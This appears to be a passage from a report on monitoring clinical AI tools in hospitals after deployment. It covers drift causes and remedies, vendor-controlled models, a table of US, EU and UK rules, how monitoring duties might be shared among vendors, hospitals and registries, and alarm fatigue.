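The cause of drift determines the remedy. A hospital can repair a broken data feed at once, but after a software update it may have to recalibrate the model or go back to the old version. Retraining may be justified when patients have changed lastingly, but usually not when the change is temporary. In New York, severe weather raised the share of missed appointments by 5.5 percentage points and lowered the model's AUROC by up to 0.084. A model retrained on those days could do worse in normal weather, so it would be better to keep the existing model and give its scores less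 weight during severe weather.

The speed of a change helps staff identify its cause. A sudden jump suggests an update, a new machine or a data fault, so staff can start by checking the dates in the inventory. Slow drift leaves more time to respond but is easier to miss. If sensitivity starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point a month, each month's result looks much like the last, but after two years sensitivity is 78%. Staff should therefore compare each result with the original baseline as well as with the previous month.

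The size of a change matters mainly because of its effect on decisions. The College describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, but their size measurements differed enough to change follow-up in about 20% of patients. The 20% figure is the better guide to how urgently the department should act.

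An error's clinical impact can matter more than its size. In New York, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%. This error is large, but it affected only 0.07% of predictions and usually results in an empty slot. In Bern, the falsely low scores could delay treatment for patients whose circulation was failing. The Bern fault would justify restricting the system immediately, while the New York fault can wait for a scheduled review.

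### When the vendor controls the model

In 2024, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their health-record supplier. These hospitals can still log the model's behaviour, because MedLog can record calls to a model without changing the model. The New York deployment monitored a model made by Epic.

Hospitals have limited ways to act on indicator results. A hospital can ignore the tool's outputs, turn the tool off, or limit it to certain patients, and some products let it change the alert threshold. It usually cannot retrain the model, and it can restore an earlier version only if the vendor still supports it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". A hospital safety officer is in that position if they can see that a model is failing but have no authority to switch it off and no contract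 that obliges the vendor to fix it.

Hospitals can fix this by settling these powers before they buy. The College's checklist for suppliers covers how they announce updates, whether they retest performance afterwards, and whether they share incidents reported by other hospitals. Hospitals that buy AI through a platform hosting several companies' models also need to know whether the platform or the model's maker supplies the monitoring data.

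Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to decide before launch who has authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding a single output, suspending the system across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Drills can show whether staff know who makes each decision.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

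As of December 2026, binding duties fall mainly on manufacturers, while most of what hospitals should do is advice.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device-reporting rules | Manufacturers and, more narrowly, hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries | Required |
| FDA guidance on real-world performance | Manufacturers | Monitor devices in use | Advised, unless the FDA makes it a condition for a device |
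| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Run a surveillance system and report serious incidents | Required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Human oversight, monitoring and logs | Postponed |
| UK medical-device regulations | Manufacturers | Run a surveillance system in proportion to risk | Required |
| UK radiation rules | Imaging providers | Keep an inventory of image-reading software | Required |
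| Royal College of Radiologists' guidance | Imaging and cancer departments | Named lead, audits, incident reports | Advised |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | US hospitals | Monitor AI tools and share safety reports | Advised |

The EU AI Act may bring the largest change for hospitals. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and organisations that use these systems must monitor them and keep their logs. However, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties on device manufacturers apply in the meantime.

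In the UK, the line between duty and advice is less clear than in the table. According to the College, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 makes hospitals responsible for checking that their suppliers have a proper surveillance system. In September 2026, a national commission recommended a staged rollout and continuous monitoring for new AI tools, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator, the MHRA (summarised in MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026)). The government has yet to respond, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

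The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules are sufficient to ensure safety. People who respond to such a call tend to have strong views, so this is weak evidence of what clinicians or the public generally think.

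The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025. They did not make it an accreditation standard.

The FDA is also looking for better ways to measure devices in use. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, but Schabacker named none and gave no timetable or budget, so the monitoring system is still only a plan. ECRI has also extended its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports.

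### Who should bear the burden

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls the unclear division of responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI an "accountability vacuum". Existing laws often don't specify who does what in practice. Vendors, hospitals or shared registries could take on the responsibility, and there are good arguments for and against each.

Vendors have advantages in testing because they know how the model works, control its updates and can spread the cost over many customers. Clinicians spent 919 hours on the evaluation of the AI scribe Hyperscribe, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to repeat such work. But vendors often lack patients' outcomes and demographic details, partly for privacy reasons, and they have a commercial interest in favourable results. The Epic Sepsis Model did worse in Michigan's independent test than Epic had reported.

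Hospitals are well placed to check AI tools locally because they hold the outcome data and know how staff use the tools. Results also differ between hospitals, as the varying alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model showed, so a vendor's average cannot replace a local check. The main objection to local checks is capacity. Detecting a given change takes the same number of cases in a small hospital as in a large one, so a small hospital has to wait longer and review a greater share of its cases. Small hospitals also tend to have less money and expertise. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to check their models locally.

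A shared registry could solve part of this problem. In the earlier example, a CUSUM chart needed about 770 cases to detect a doubling of an AI scribe's omission rate from 1% to 2%. A hospital with 50 relevant visits a month would wait about 15 months. If a faulty update affected 20 such hospitals and they pooled their data, they would wait just over three weeks. But if the rate doubled in only one of the 20, the pooled rate would rise only from 1% to 1.05%, and the registry would probably miss it. A registry is therefore much better at finding faults in a product than faults in one hospital's data feed or workflow.

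Pooling also requires common definitions, safeguards for patient data, and funding. The College already runs a voluntary registry where UK departments can find others that use the same tool. MedLog's developers propose that hospitals keep the full records and share only de-identified data.

Professional bodies favour dividing the work. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. A sensible division would depend on what each party can see and change. Vendors would test every update and supply logs, hospitals would check local data and outcomes, and a registry would look for faults that several sites share. A small hospital could then limit its own work to monitoring a few severe hazards and checking incoming data,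 with a clear right to switch the tool off. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that monitoring duties will benefit patients only if regulators enforce them and someone funds the work.

More monitoring can also overwhelm staff, because false alarms add up across charts. With 50 AI tools, ten indicators for each and the earlier rate of one false alarm per chart every 16 months, staff would face about 31 false alarms a month. If ten real faults a year each triggered an alarm as well, fewer than 3% of alarms would be real, and staff could easily start dismissing them unread.

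Most research on alarm fatigue concerns clinicians at the bedside, but some of the remedies should also work for AI monitoring. Staff can combine alarms that share a cause, since one broken data feed may set off alarms on dozens of charts. They can also record what each alarm led to and retire indicators that never change a decision, unless the indicator guards against a rare but severe harm. As in Bern, they can silence alarms where the log shows they add little, though they should keep recording those alarms to check later whether silencing them was safe.
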